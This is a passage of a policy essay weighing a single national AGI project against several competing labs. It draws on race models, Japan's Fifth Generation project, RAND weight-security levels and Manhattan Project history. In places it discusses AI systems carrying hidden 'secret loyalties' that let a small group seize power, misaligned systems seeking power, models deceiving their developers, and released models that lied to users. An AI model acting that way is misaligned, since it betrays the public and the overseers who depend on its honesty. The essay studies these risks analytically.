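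How much his objection matters depends on how much discovery the work still needs. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", argued in *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (Reason, 1983), a review of a book urging the United States to answer Japan's computer programme, that an Apollo-style project was impossible for AI. Apollo's planners could see a route to the end that required no new science, so they pushed whatever belonged to the plan and ruthlessly cut everything else. In AI, no one could tell which research would turn out to be relevant. Scaling up a known method is closer to Apollo than the AI research of McCarthy's time was, and the 100-day run that Berg and Ho describe is largely a matter of engineering. But a project that relied only on scale would succeed only if the method it started with was good enough.

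### How many approaches to pay for

Economists have studied such bets mathematically. In a 1961 article, Richard Nelson of RAND, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, asked how many competing designs the Air Force should pay for when it could not tell which was best. Scherer goes through Nelson's example of a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40 per cent chance of turning out well, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise, finishing takes another $100 million and 50 months.

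Building two prototypes instead of one lowers the expected cost from $90 million to $88 million and the expected time from 58 months to 50.8, because the second prototype makes the Air Force less likely to end up with a bad design. A third raises the expected cost but saves more time, and it is worth having if each month of delay costs $1 million. Nelson concluded that "we should be wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts".

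Scherer replies that Nelson left out the option of having the Air Force build one prototype and start a second only if the first disappointed. With up to three attempts in a row, the expected cost is $80.4 million, less than with any number of simultaneous prototypes, but the expected time rises to 65.7 months. Running approaches in parallel therefore mainly saves time. It is most worthwhile when success is very valuable and any one approach is likely to fail.

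The size of the gain depends on how different the approaches are. Suppose that five independent teams each have a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. Now suppose that all five rely on the same assumption, which has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that each team has a 60 per cent chance of success if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each team's overall chance is still 30 per cent, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or about 49 per cent. Two independent teams would have a slightly better chance, at 51 per cent.

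Splitting the compute also lowers each team's chance of success when scale matters. If a merged project would have a 60 per cent chance, five independent teams with a fifth of the chips each would need about a 17 per cent chance each to match the merged project's odds that at least one team succeeds. At 10 per cent each, those odds fall to 41 per cent. Developers may need the largest run they can afford to get more out of a known method, which favours merging. But a small team with moderate compute may have nearly as good a chance as a large one of finding a new method, in which case five teams are much better than one.

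In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) recommends parallel projects most strongly when the advance sought is large, the best approach is very uncertain, and prototypes are cheap compared with the final system. AI research meets the first two conditions but only partly meets the third. Developers can test many ideas on small models, but they can see the value of some ideas only in a large, expensive training run.

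A single funder can pay for parallel projects. The Air Force would have paid for every prototype in Nelson's example, and the wartime government paid for several routes to the atomic bomb. A merged AI project could likewise run many small experiments at once and then use its pooled chips to scale up the most successful approach. It could also make its teams share what they learned, a benefit that competing companies mostly forgo. Scherer found that the case for parallel work is stronger when simultaneous projects learn from each other.

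I would be easy for such a project to narrow its research all the same.

 

The project's director would have to defend the budget every year, and the most unusual experiments would be the easiest to cut. McCarthy warned in Reason that under a single government plan, the group with the best political skills might get its ideas adopted. He noted that the integrated circuits of his day came from an approach the government had declined to support in 1960. Private investors make similar mistakes, but a researcher rejected by one can go to another.

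Competition does not guarantee variety either. The leading AI companies sell to the same customers, hire from the same pool of people and train large language models in broadly similar ways, so their chances of failure are probably closely linked. *The road not taken*, a theoretical study of competing firms' research choices, finds a case for government subsidies to projects with high development costs and high potential payoffs. Many separate funders are more likely than one planner to keep supporting cheap, unfashionable ideas. A public funder can add most by paying for expensive ideas that every company avoids, which it can do without taking over the companies' training runs.

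### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a ten-year national AI programme to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason with knowledge as well as process data. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the announced aim was a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. The newspaper compared the plan to the American Moon landing and described it as a multibillion-dollar effort to pool the resources of Japan's leading computer companies. The actual project was much smaller. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives its cost as ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and its staff as around 100 young engineers.

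The planners chose logic programming as their single technical approach at the start. In logic programming, a programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. To do this quickly, the project would build machines with many processors working in parallel. McCarthy visited in the early 1980s and expected the machines to succeed, since building them was straightforward engineering. He doubted that the project would achieve intelligence, because that needed discoveries that nobody could schedule. He asked who was working on common sense and was told that no one was.

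He was largely right. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist who had believed in the approach, reported at the end of the ten years that the project had met its technological goals. Its applications showed the practicality of logic programming but "not its conclusive superiority", and the commercial use its supporters had hoped for had not followed. Shapiro partly blamed the short time left for applications, but mainly blamed the project's staff developing them in an artificial setting, away from people who needed them. A harsher New York Times story, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, reported that the project had missed many of its goals and that the computer industry had moved in another direction since 1982. MITI offered the software free to anyone.

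Some of the project's defenders say critics judged it by the wrong standard. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that the aim was publicly funded basic research for international benefit, never industrial competitiveness. That is hard to reconcile with the publicity of 1982, though it fits the decision to give the software away. Treleaven (1992), in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, responds to the criticism that the project was wrong to rely on logic alone. He says there was no alternative at the time, and that neural networks, the kind of system behind today's models, were "a good seven years away". If he is right, the planners made a reasonable choice in 1982 but were wrong to keep to it after better options appeared.

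One project of this size cannot settle whether planning works for AI. A hundred engineers were few even then, and Japan's computer companies continued their own research, so the project does not show what happens when a government merges a whole industry. Private investors also backed the wrong machines in the 1980s, when American companies selling specialised AI computers failed. The project also did not test today's main argument for pooling, because its planners were trying to invent a new kind of computer, whereas a merged project would start with a method that already improves with scale.

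The case does offer some evidence about pooling researchers. Odagiri et al. (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, conclude that the spread of new knowledge was the project's most important benefit, though they doubt the project is a model for others. Companies lent their engineers to a temporary institute, which helped spread knowledge in a country where researchers rarely changed employers. The loans McCarthy described lasted three years, after which the engineers could take what they had learned back to competing firms. They could not have done so if a permanent project had absorbed those firms.

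## Would one project be safer than several competing ones?

A merged project that made discoveries more slowly could still be worth having if it made a disaster less likely. Supporters of a merger argue that developers without domestic rivals would have less reason to hurry, and that one set of weights would be easier to guard than several. The main objection is that whoever ran the project would have enormous power.

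Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar examined all three issues in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024; updated March 2025), which they call a rough research note. They tentatively conclude that centralising would probably do more harm than good. By centralising, they mean merging the Western projects or closing all but the leading one, so that only one organisation does pre-training. Several companies whose training runs need a regulator's approval would not count. They treat "Western" as nearly the same as "American".

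### Why competitors cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a small mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

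A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. The team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of an equally careful rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, so *se*/μ = 1/*n*, which gives

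*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When *e* = 1 and μ = 1, two teams each choose *s* = 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, *s* falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. A team that knows it is weak has reason to take risks, and a strong team that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead. The table gives the risk of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ = 2, which means that differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the advantage from abandoning all precautions.

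| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams can reduce the risk in one case, when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team rarely beats four others. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

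In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because no one could tell how hard the problem was. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so the right-hand column probably describes them better.

The model assumes that a lone team is perfectly safe because it loses nothing by taking every precaution, so the model isn't evidence that a single project would be safe in practice. A real team might hurry to please a president, or miss a danger that its staff did not understand.

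The formula is more useful for a merger that leaves a foreign rival in the race. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the risk depends on *e* × *n*, so going from three teams to two lowers the risk only if enmity (*e*) rises by less than half. With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, three teams face a 33 per cent risk. Merging two of them removes the risk if enmity stays the same, but raises it to 50 per cent if *e* rises to 1. A national project that a president announced as a way to beat China could have that effect. But a merged project would probably start further ahead of its rival, and the model leaves this out.

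### How much time a merger would buy

A developer with a large lead can slow down without being overtaken. Suppose an American company is 24 months from AGI, with a domestic rival six months behind the leader and a Chinese developer twelve months behind the leader. The leader can spend almost six months on extra safety work and still finish first. If it merges with its domestic rival, it can spend almost twelve. The extra six months would be especially valuable near the end of the project, when there would be a powerful system to study.

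However, the Chinese developer might speed up. If the merger prompted China to pool its own resources and the work went 20 per cent faster, the developer would finish its remaining 36 months of work in 30, and the whole gain would disappear. Six months of disruption at the American laboratories would also cancel the gain, and the two together would leave no lead. Pooled compute would help the merged project, since each month it saved would add a month to the lead.

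Most recent estimates put Chinese models less than 12 months behind American ones. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. In March 2026 the best American model was 2.7 per cent ahead of the best Chinese one on Arena, which ranks models by users' preferences, according to Fortune (2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on another index in July but had fallen to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

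The gap then seems to have widened. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November that Epoch put one leading Chinese model six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and that the gap might reach nine months. All these figures compare released models, and nobody outside the companies knows how far apart their unreleased models are.

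The leading American companies are much closer to each other than to their Chinese rivals. In Epoch's data, the models that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic released within four weeks in late 2025 had scores that differed by a few points, with overlapping margins of error. If the nearest domestic rival is one month behind and China is seven, a merger would still add about six months to the leader's head start.

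China may also find it hard to speed up. Tom's Hardware reported that tighter American rules on renting chips abroad had apparently led Zhipu to delay releases. Davidson and Hadshar expect China to respond to a merger by racing harder, but they list a shortage of Chinese compute as one reason they could be wrong. The evidence from 2026 makes that more likely.

A government would still have to use the lead to work on safety. If it had justified the merger by the need to beat China, it might find slowing down politically harder than before. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Chinese models had stayed behind throughout the previous year, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up. Qian concludes that fear of losing could become a permanent argument against slowing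 down, however large the lead grows.

Regulation could allow as much time for safety work without a merger. If the law required both American companies in the example to do just under twelve months of safety work, they could use most of their lead over China for it without either falling behind the other. Davidson and Hadshar think such regulation is feasible and that competition also has some benefits. Competing companies have reason to look for faults in each other's systems, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

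One commenter on the analysis doubted that customers would reward safety. In 2025 several companies released models that plainly lied to users, and many people, including the commenter, switched to them because they were more capable. One of the authors agreed that this was evidence against relying on customers, but did not expect an ordinary government project to do much better. The authors' confidence in regulation also looks less justified now, since by the end of November 2026 Congress had still not passed a law letting the government block training runs.

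### Whether more projects mean more chances of disaster

Having fewer projects could reduce risk even if nobody is racing. The commenter on Davidson and Hadshar who doubted that customers would reward safety also compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn, where some balls are aligned systems, which do what their makers intend, and others are misaligned. If one misaligned system can cause a catastrophe, each new project adds to the risk because it adds a draw. If each project independently has a 5 per cent chance of producing a misaligned system, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent with two projects and about 23 per cent with five.

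The calculation assumes that the projects fail independently. The leading companies train their models in similar ways, so their failures would probably be linked, and extra projects would add less danger than the calculation implies.

One of the authors replied that each extra project is also another attempt to make AI safe. A single responsible laboratory might find a method that others could use, or produce convincing evidence that ordinary training leads AI systems to seek power. So five projects, two of which succeed, might be better than one project with a two-in-five chance of success. The commenter thought a shared solution would probably reduce the risk, but doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors.

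Their disagreement depends on whether attack is easier than defence. If one misaligned system can do irreversible damage before aligned systems stop it, two successes out of five are not enough. If aligned systems can contain it, having several projects reduces the risk somewhat, because if there were only one project and its system were misaligned, no equally capable system could oppose it. The author thought that for the next few years one good laboratory could do more good than one bad one could do harm, but that this might reverse once AI could design weapons able to end the world.

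John Wentworth commented that Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important effect of centralisation, which is that it would greatly slow AI progress. They had counted bureaucracy against a merger because it could reduce the lead over China. Someone who mainly fears misaligned AI could count this delay as a benefit, because it gives safety researchers more time.

Wentworth used the example of nuclear fusion, where he said many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until supporters of one design, the tokamak, won most of the public money and research on alternatives largely stopped. Another commenter replied that fusion had needed better magnets and electronics, which no funding arrangement could have supplied in the 1960s. The case does not show whether centralisation delayed fusion, and AI differs because its developers already have a method that improves with scale.

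Even if a merger did slow progress, bureaucracy might delay safety experiments as much as training runs, which is why one author objected to it. But a single project could also pause more deliberately. If its researchers saw early signs that a model was deceiving them, they would need to convince only one management to stop, and no domestic rival would overtake them while they investigated.

### Keeping the weights from thieves

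A lead is little use if a rival can steal the finished weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report *Securing AI Model Weights* and listed 38 methods of attack, from tricking staff into giving up passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. The report defines five security levels, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the last. A company at level 3 can probably stop criminal gangs and its own disgruntled employees. At level 4 it can stop most routine operations by leading state hackers, who can each carry out more than 100 a year. Level 5 is meant to stop the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority.

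At level 4, a developer isolates the computers that store the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave them. Because the weights are so large, this limit slows theft without blocking ordinary text answers. Copying a two-terabyte model over a connection limited to 100 kilobytes a second would take more than seven months. RAND also recommends four independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who knows a secret flaw in one still has to get through the others.

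Level 5 calls for eight layers of security, an isolated storage network, and protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence. In 2024 RAND judged that no one could yet achieve this, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. Experts disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. State ownership doesn't guarantee security either, since hackers have broken into several American intelligence agencies.

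An industry group has since started to work out the details. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to withstand attackers equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would put training and internal use on a network with no outside connection and keep the weights in still more isolated enclaves, each inside a single facility. Staff would have to carry large data transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives. This might make it infeasible to spread one training run over several sites, which a merged project could need to do to get enough electricity.

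The same draft describes its staff vetting as the closest private companies can get to government security clearances, but leaves open whether it would be good enough. The government could help through classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers, none of which requires a merger. One of the Forethought analysis's authors expected the US government to be able to provide two to five projects with level 4 security, and perhaps level 5.

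A single project would have fewer systems to defend. One commenter gave the example of a thief with a 50 per cent chance of breaking into one centralised project. If three companies had similar models and the thief had to divide their effort, each break-in might have only a 33 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be 70 per cent. To match the single project's risk, each company would have to keep its own below about 21 per cent.

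Davidson and Hadshar accept that a merged project would probably be harder to steal from, but they expect attackers to try harder and sooner. A merger would signal that the United States considered AGI decisive, and China might then begin serious attempts before the defences were ready. A national project with 1,000 employees would also have more people to bribe or blackmail than three companies with 100 each. A merger might therefore stop terrorists and weaker states from getting the weights while doing little to stop China, which has the most skill and would have the most to gain.

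Another commenter objected that the authors were comparing projects at the same date, when they should compare them at the same level of capability. If pooled compute gives the merged project a dangerous model a year earlier, its weights are more attractive to thieves because the model is better. At equal capability, the better-defended project should have its weights stolen less often. The authors agreed that their thinking was partly confused, but maintained that the merger itself would give China a stronger motive to steal them.

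Rivals can also take more than weights. In a later report, RAND found that research methods are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A merger would let each company's researchers learn the others' methods, so one spy could learn more. The Korea Times reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of copying capabilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Securing the weights does not prevent distillation. A project could avoid it by not offering its best model to the public, but then people could not use that model.

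### Power over the project, and the project's power

A single project would have more computing power and expertise than any company does now, and no domestic rival could match its systems. Davidson and Hadshar worry partly about losing people who could expose misconduct. Today OpenAI's engineers have both the skill and a commercial reason to point out a flaw in a Google model. After a merger, most people able to judge the project managers' claims would work for those managers.

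A single project might also give the public less access to the technology. Competing companies sell new models quickly and cheaply because customers can go elsewhere. One commenter argued that a monopoly would have an even stronger reason to sell, since it could charge far more. One author replied that a monopoly could earn that money from older models and keep the best for itself. If advanced AI greatly increases what its users can achieve, keeping the best models inside the project would give the people there a large advantage over everyone else.

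A merger would also increase the White House's involvement. Any government is likely to involve itself in AGI development, but a president can supervise one project much more closely than six. The state would gain control of the AI, and the project would gain access to the state's money, intelligence and legal powers. A court or legislature trying to restrain the state or the project would then have to contend with their combined power.

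In the worst case, a small group could use a single project to seize power. Davidson and Hadshar describe "secret loyalties", hidden tendencies in an AI system that make it serve its developers or a small clique. If ministries and armed forces came to rely on such a system, its controllers might carry out a coup without persuading many soldiers or officials to help. With several projects, experts at each could test the others' models for secret loyalties, while a single project would mostly have to test its own. Competition does not remove the danger, because a company head could use a fierce race as an excuse to skip the tests.

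Davidson and Hadshar also describe a case in which centralising would spread power more evenly. If competing American companies would otherwise get so far ahead that the United States could dominate the world, a slower merged project might leave China with enough power to prevent that. They give this possibility little weight because it depends on many conditions.

Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, which would preserve some public access. The government could publish the project's capabilities and risk assessments, and bar the project from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. If several countries owned the project, they might also check one another.

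The most developed version of this idea is a "Pre-Training Project", which would pre-train models, assess them for catastrophic risks, and do only the further training those two tasks require. More than five private companies would then adapt the models, build products and sell access. The project would be the only Western organisation able to increase pre-training compute, so there would be no domestic race to do so, but it could not charge customers monopoly prices or use the models for politics.

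Even so, the project would keep considerable power. It would be allowed to train AI agents to do AI research, so its staff could use the most capable systems before anyone else. It could also favour some companies by giving them new models earlier. Giving every company a copy of the weights would reduce the security benefit. Companies could instead adapt the models through a restricted connection, but the project would then control what each could build.

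Davidson and Hadshar think that rules on a single project would always be a weaker check than competition. A government can drop a transparency rule just by changing its policy, while a company that stops selling good products loses customers to its rivals. Davidson and Hadshar had not seen a plan that would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

They prefer to limit the leading company's advantage while keeping several projects. A regulator could make the leader offer cheap access to models close to its best, and could also make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. Both rules would make it harder for one company to dominate, but selling weights would give thieves more copies to try to steal. One commenter made the broader objection that nobody would want many independent owners of weapons of mass destruction.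 One author did not want that either, but thought it an open question whether regulation and security could restrict the most dangerous technologies without restricting the number of projects.

### Weighing dictatorship against loss of control

Davidson and Hadshar judged that the likely increase in concentrated power would outweigh the likely gains in safety. Their verdict depends heavily on their estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10 per cent. Suppose a merger would reduce that risk by a fifth. If the risk starts at 10 per cent, it falls by two percentage points, which a small increase in the risk of dictatorship could outweigh. If it starts at 50 per cent, it falls by ten points, and someone could reasonably accept a much larger political risk in exchange. Davidson and Hadshar did not model this trade-off, and no available data can settle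 the probability of either catastrophe or dictatorship.

Their advice would change if a merger were inevitable, since people could then do more good by designing it well. Rising training costs push towards fewer projects, but if sales bring in more than twice the cost of developing AGI, two developers can split the market and both make a profit. Competition law also discourages monopolies, and a government can get what it needs for defence through contracts.

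They expect the quality of the arrangement to matter more than whether there is one project or several, because a government that could run a national project responsibly could probably also regulate six companies. One of them later wrote that two projects would probably be better than either one or six. Compared with six, two would remove most of the domestic race and leave fewer sets of weights to protect, and each could still expose the other's misconduct.

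## Does the Manhattan Project comparison fit AI?

Americans who want a single national AGI project often describe it as a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, helped popularise the comparison in June 2024 with a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*. In its fourth chapter, *The Project*, he forecast that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

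Aschenbrenner expected officials to become alarmed in 2026 or 2027, perhaps after an AI system helped a novice make a biological weapon or broke into critical infrastructure on its own. The leading companies would then merge, more or less voluntarily. Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined a joint venture of AI developers, cloud providers and the state, which the Pentagon would treat much as it treats Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He did not think the government had to own the companies.

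He called this a prediction, but he also argued for it. In his view, no chief executive should command a technology that could defeat an army, and no company could stop China from stealing it unless the intelligence agencies helped. He also thought regulation would be too slow for the last year of development, when someone might have to decide quickly whether to delay a training run for three months because safety tests were ambiguous. He was not confident that a government project would decide well, but he expected start-ups to do worse. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objected that the essay's early date for AGI depends on assumptions that need more scrutiny.

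In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a similar proposal. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give items those companies need a "DX" rating, the highest priority in American defence purchasing. Neither measure would transfer ownership of a company or a model. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's blog, complained on the day of publication that the commission was calling for a race on "threadbare evidence".

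US officials have since invoked the Manhattan Project more than they have followed its model. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). That same month, Axios (2025) reported that the administration and Congress wanted to outcompete China but preferred a light touch with the industry. The Genesis Mission also drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project at its launch (FedScoop), but its work is in applied science.

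In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the essay's forecasts in May 2026 and found that most of the technical ones had come true or were on course, but the political ones had done badly. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, the democracies had not formed a coalition, and the government had loosened export controls.

In October 2026 Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it will coordinate federal agencies and has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The force will not build anything itself, and the attorney general, Todd Blanche, said in November that development "will continue to be powered by American innovators" (Engadget's *DOJ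 just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)).

The commission also seems to have shifted its focus. USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control every stage of AI production, from chips to weights. The summary in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists proposals for security checks on Chinese open-weight models and for proof that chip exports to China do not use up capacity the United States needs, but it does not mention an AGI project.

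Aschenbrenner could still be right, since his forecast runs to 2028 and he expected the government to act late. He pointed out that it had also been late to start the Manhattan Project.

### How the wartime project worked

Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that an atomic bomb might be possible. According to *Situational Awareness*, the physicist Enrico Fermi then waited months for $6,000 of research money, and in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. The full-scale effort began that December.

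The Army Corps of Engineers took charge of the project in 1942 and gave the command to Leslie Groves, who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Universities did much of the research. A team in Chicago built the first reactor, and J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which the University of California ran under contract. Companies built and operated the factories, which the government owned. DuPont, a chemical company, built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee.

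By the end of 1945 the project had cost about $1.9 billion, less than 1 per cent of one year's GDP, and at its peak it employed around 125,000 people. The factories at Hanford and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took more than four-fifths of the money, while Los Alamos took about 4 per cent.

Groves could not tell in 1942 which way of making bomb material would work, so he paid for several. A uranium bomb needs uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest. The alternative was plutonium, which forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor.

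| Route | Plant and operator | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Separating uranium with magnets | Y-12, Oak Ridge; Tennessee Eastman | Did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
| Forcing uranium gas through fine barriers | K-25, Oak Ridge; Union Carbide | Supplied partly enriched uranium to Y-12 in 1945; became the main American method after the war |
| Separating liquid uranium compounds by heat | S-50, Oak Ridge; Fercleve | Supplied slightly enriched uranium to the other plants in 1945 |
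| Spinning uranium gas in centrifuges | No full-scale plant | Groves's advisers dropped it in late 1942; it is the standard method today |
| Making plutonium in reactors | Hanford; DuPont | Supplied the first test and the Nagasaki bomb |

None of the three uranium plants was fast enough alone, so engineers ended up running them in sequence. The plutonium route nearly failed because the planned bomb design would not work. Los Alamos had intended to use a gun that fired one piece of plutonium into another. In spring 1944, Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors contained an isotope that splits spontaneously. The spontaneous splitting would start the chain reaction too early, and the bomb would blow itself apart before much of the plutonium had reacted.

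Oppenheimer abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944 and reorganised the laboratory in August around implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. A small group had been working on implosion since 1943. Without it, Hanford, which took about a fifth of the budget, would have produced nothing of use in the war. The team tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. They trusted the uranium gun design enough to use it on Hiroshima three weeks later without a full test.

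Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, which is nearly right. Officials hid its funding in the army budget but told a handful of congressional leaders about the project in 1944. Harry Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat this secrecy and suggests that the Senate should confirm the leading officials of an AI project.

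The Americans started the project because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost all his colleagues stayed. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, work at Los Alamos sped up, and the United States used the bombs on Japan in August. This history suggests that an AI project might not slow down once its rival had fallen behind.

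### Where the comparison breaks down

The Manhattan Project's physicists knew from theory what to measure. In 1942 they did not know how to build a bomb, but they had good reason to think that enough uranium-235 would explode. They later needed only a few months of measurements on plutonium to rule out a gun-type plutonium bomb. AI developers have no comparable theory of intelligence. They can predict roughly how much a model's error will fall when they add compute, but they have to train the model to find out what it can do and whether it behaves as they intended.

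Groves could order whole factories for a product whose basic properties he knew, whereas the director of an AI project could order data centres on the same scale and still not know whether a model trained in them would be AGI. This difference is real but easy to exaggerate. Los Alamos needed a long series of trial explosions to get implosion to work, and the predictable gains from scale give AI developers some basis for planning.

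It would also be hard to say when an AI project had finished. The first atomic bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, and nobody who saw it doubted that it worked. USCC defines AGI as systems that match or exceed people in all cognitive domains and surpass "the sharpest human minds at every task". A model could prove new theorems and still be poor at running an office, so a government that adopted this definition might keep racing for years after it had the capabilities it cared about. It would be just as hard to tell whether China had won. Aschenbrenner would answer that the most important threshold is when AI systems can do AI research themselves, because progress may then become so fast that a lead of months is decisive. But progress would probably speed up gradually, so even that threshold would have no clear date.

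The Manhattan Project also had no industry to take over, because no company was making enriched uranium or plutonium in 1942. The government built one and bought up much of the world's available uranium ore. Today private companies own the data centres and employ the researchers, who did not join a wartime project and could resign if moved to one. Even a third of what the four biggest companies plan to invest in 2026 would be, as a share of GDP, twice the Manhattan Project's peak spending. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, because very few factories can make them. A government could control the supply of chips, but most of those factories are in Taiwan.

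Secrecy failed in the 1940s and would probably matter more now. Klaus Fuchs and other spies at Los Alamos gave the Soviet Union the implosion design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union still needed four years after Nagasaki because it also had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. This supports Aschenbrenner's demand for much better security, but a single security failure could also erase the project's whole lead. The basic methods are already public. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, by the former US officials Chessen and Martell (2025), points out that knowledge of transformers, the design behind today's language models, has been spreading around the world since 2017.

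AI has commercial customers, and of all the differences from the Manhattan Project, this one would cause a government the most trouble. The army was the only customer for the atomic bomb, so Groves lost no sales by keeping it secret. Gibbons cites two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of a powerful general-purpose model. If a national AI project stopped selling its models, it would need taxes to replace the lost income, but if it kept selling them, it would be exposed to distillation.

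Aschenbrenner replies that civilian use would come later. Boeing built bombers with the military before it used the technology in the 707 airliner, and he expects AI companies to return to private products once the dangerous period has passed. This is a reasonable account of aircraft, but AI differs because hundreds of millions of people already use it, whereas airlines were not flying the bombers when the war began. A government would have to take the newest models away from these users or stop improving the ones they have.

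### What still carries over

The comparison is a much better guide to how a state can mobilise industry. Groves got the right to use the government's highest priority rating, so his contractors could get scarce materials ahead of other war work. When copper ran short, he borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the magnets at Oak Ridge. DuPont started up the first large reactor at Hanford about a year after construction began. The DX rating in the commission's plan would give AI developers similar priority, and this part of the plan requires no merger.

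The strategy of pursuing several technical approaches at once also applies to AI, though the industry now uses it less than Groves did. He funded several because he thought losing a year would be worse than building a useless factory. Chessen and Martell want public money to support approaches that investors neglect, partly in case China succeeds with one of them. But a well-funded planner can also drop the method that eventually prevails, as the Manhattan Project did with the centrifuge.

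### Apollo as an alternative

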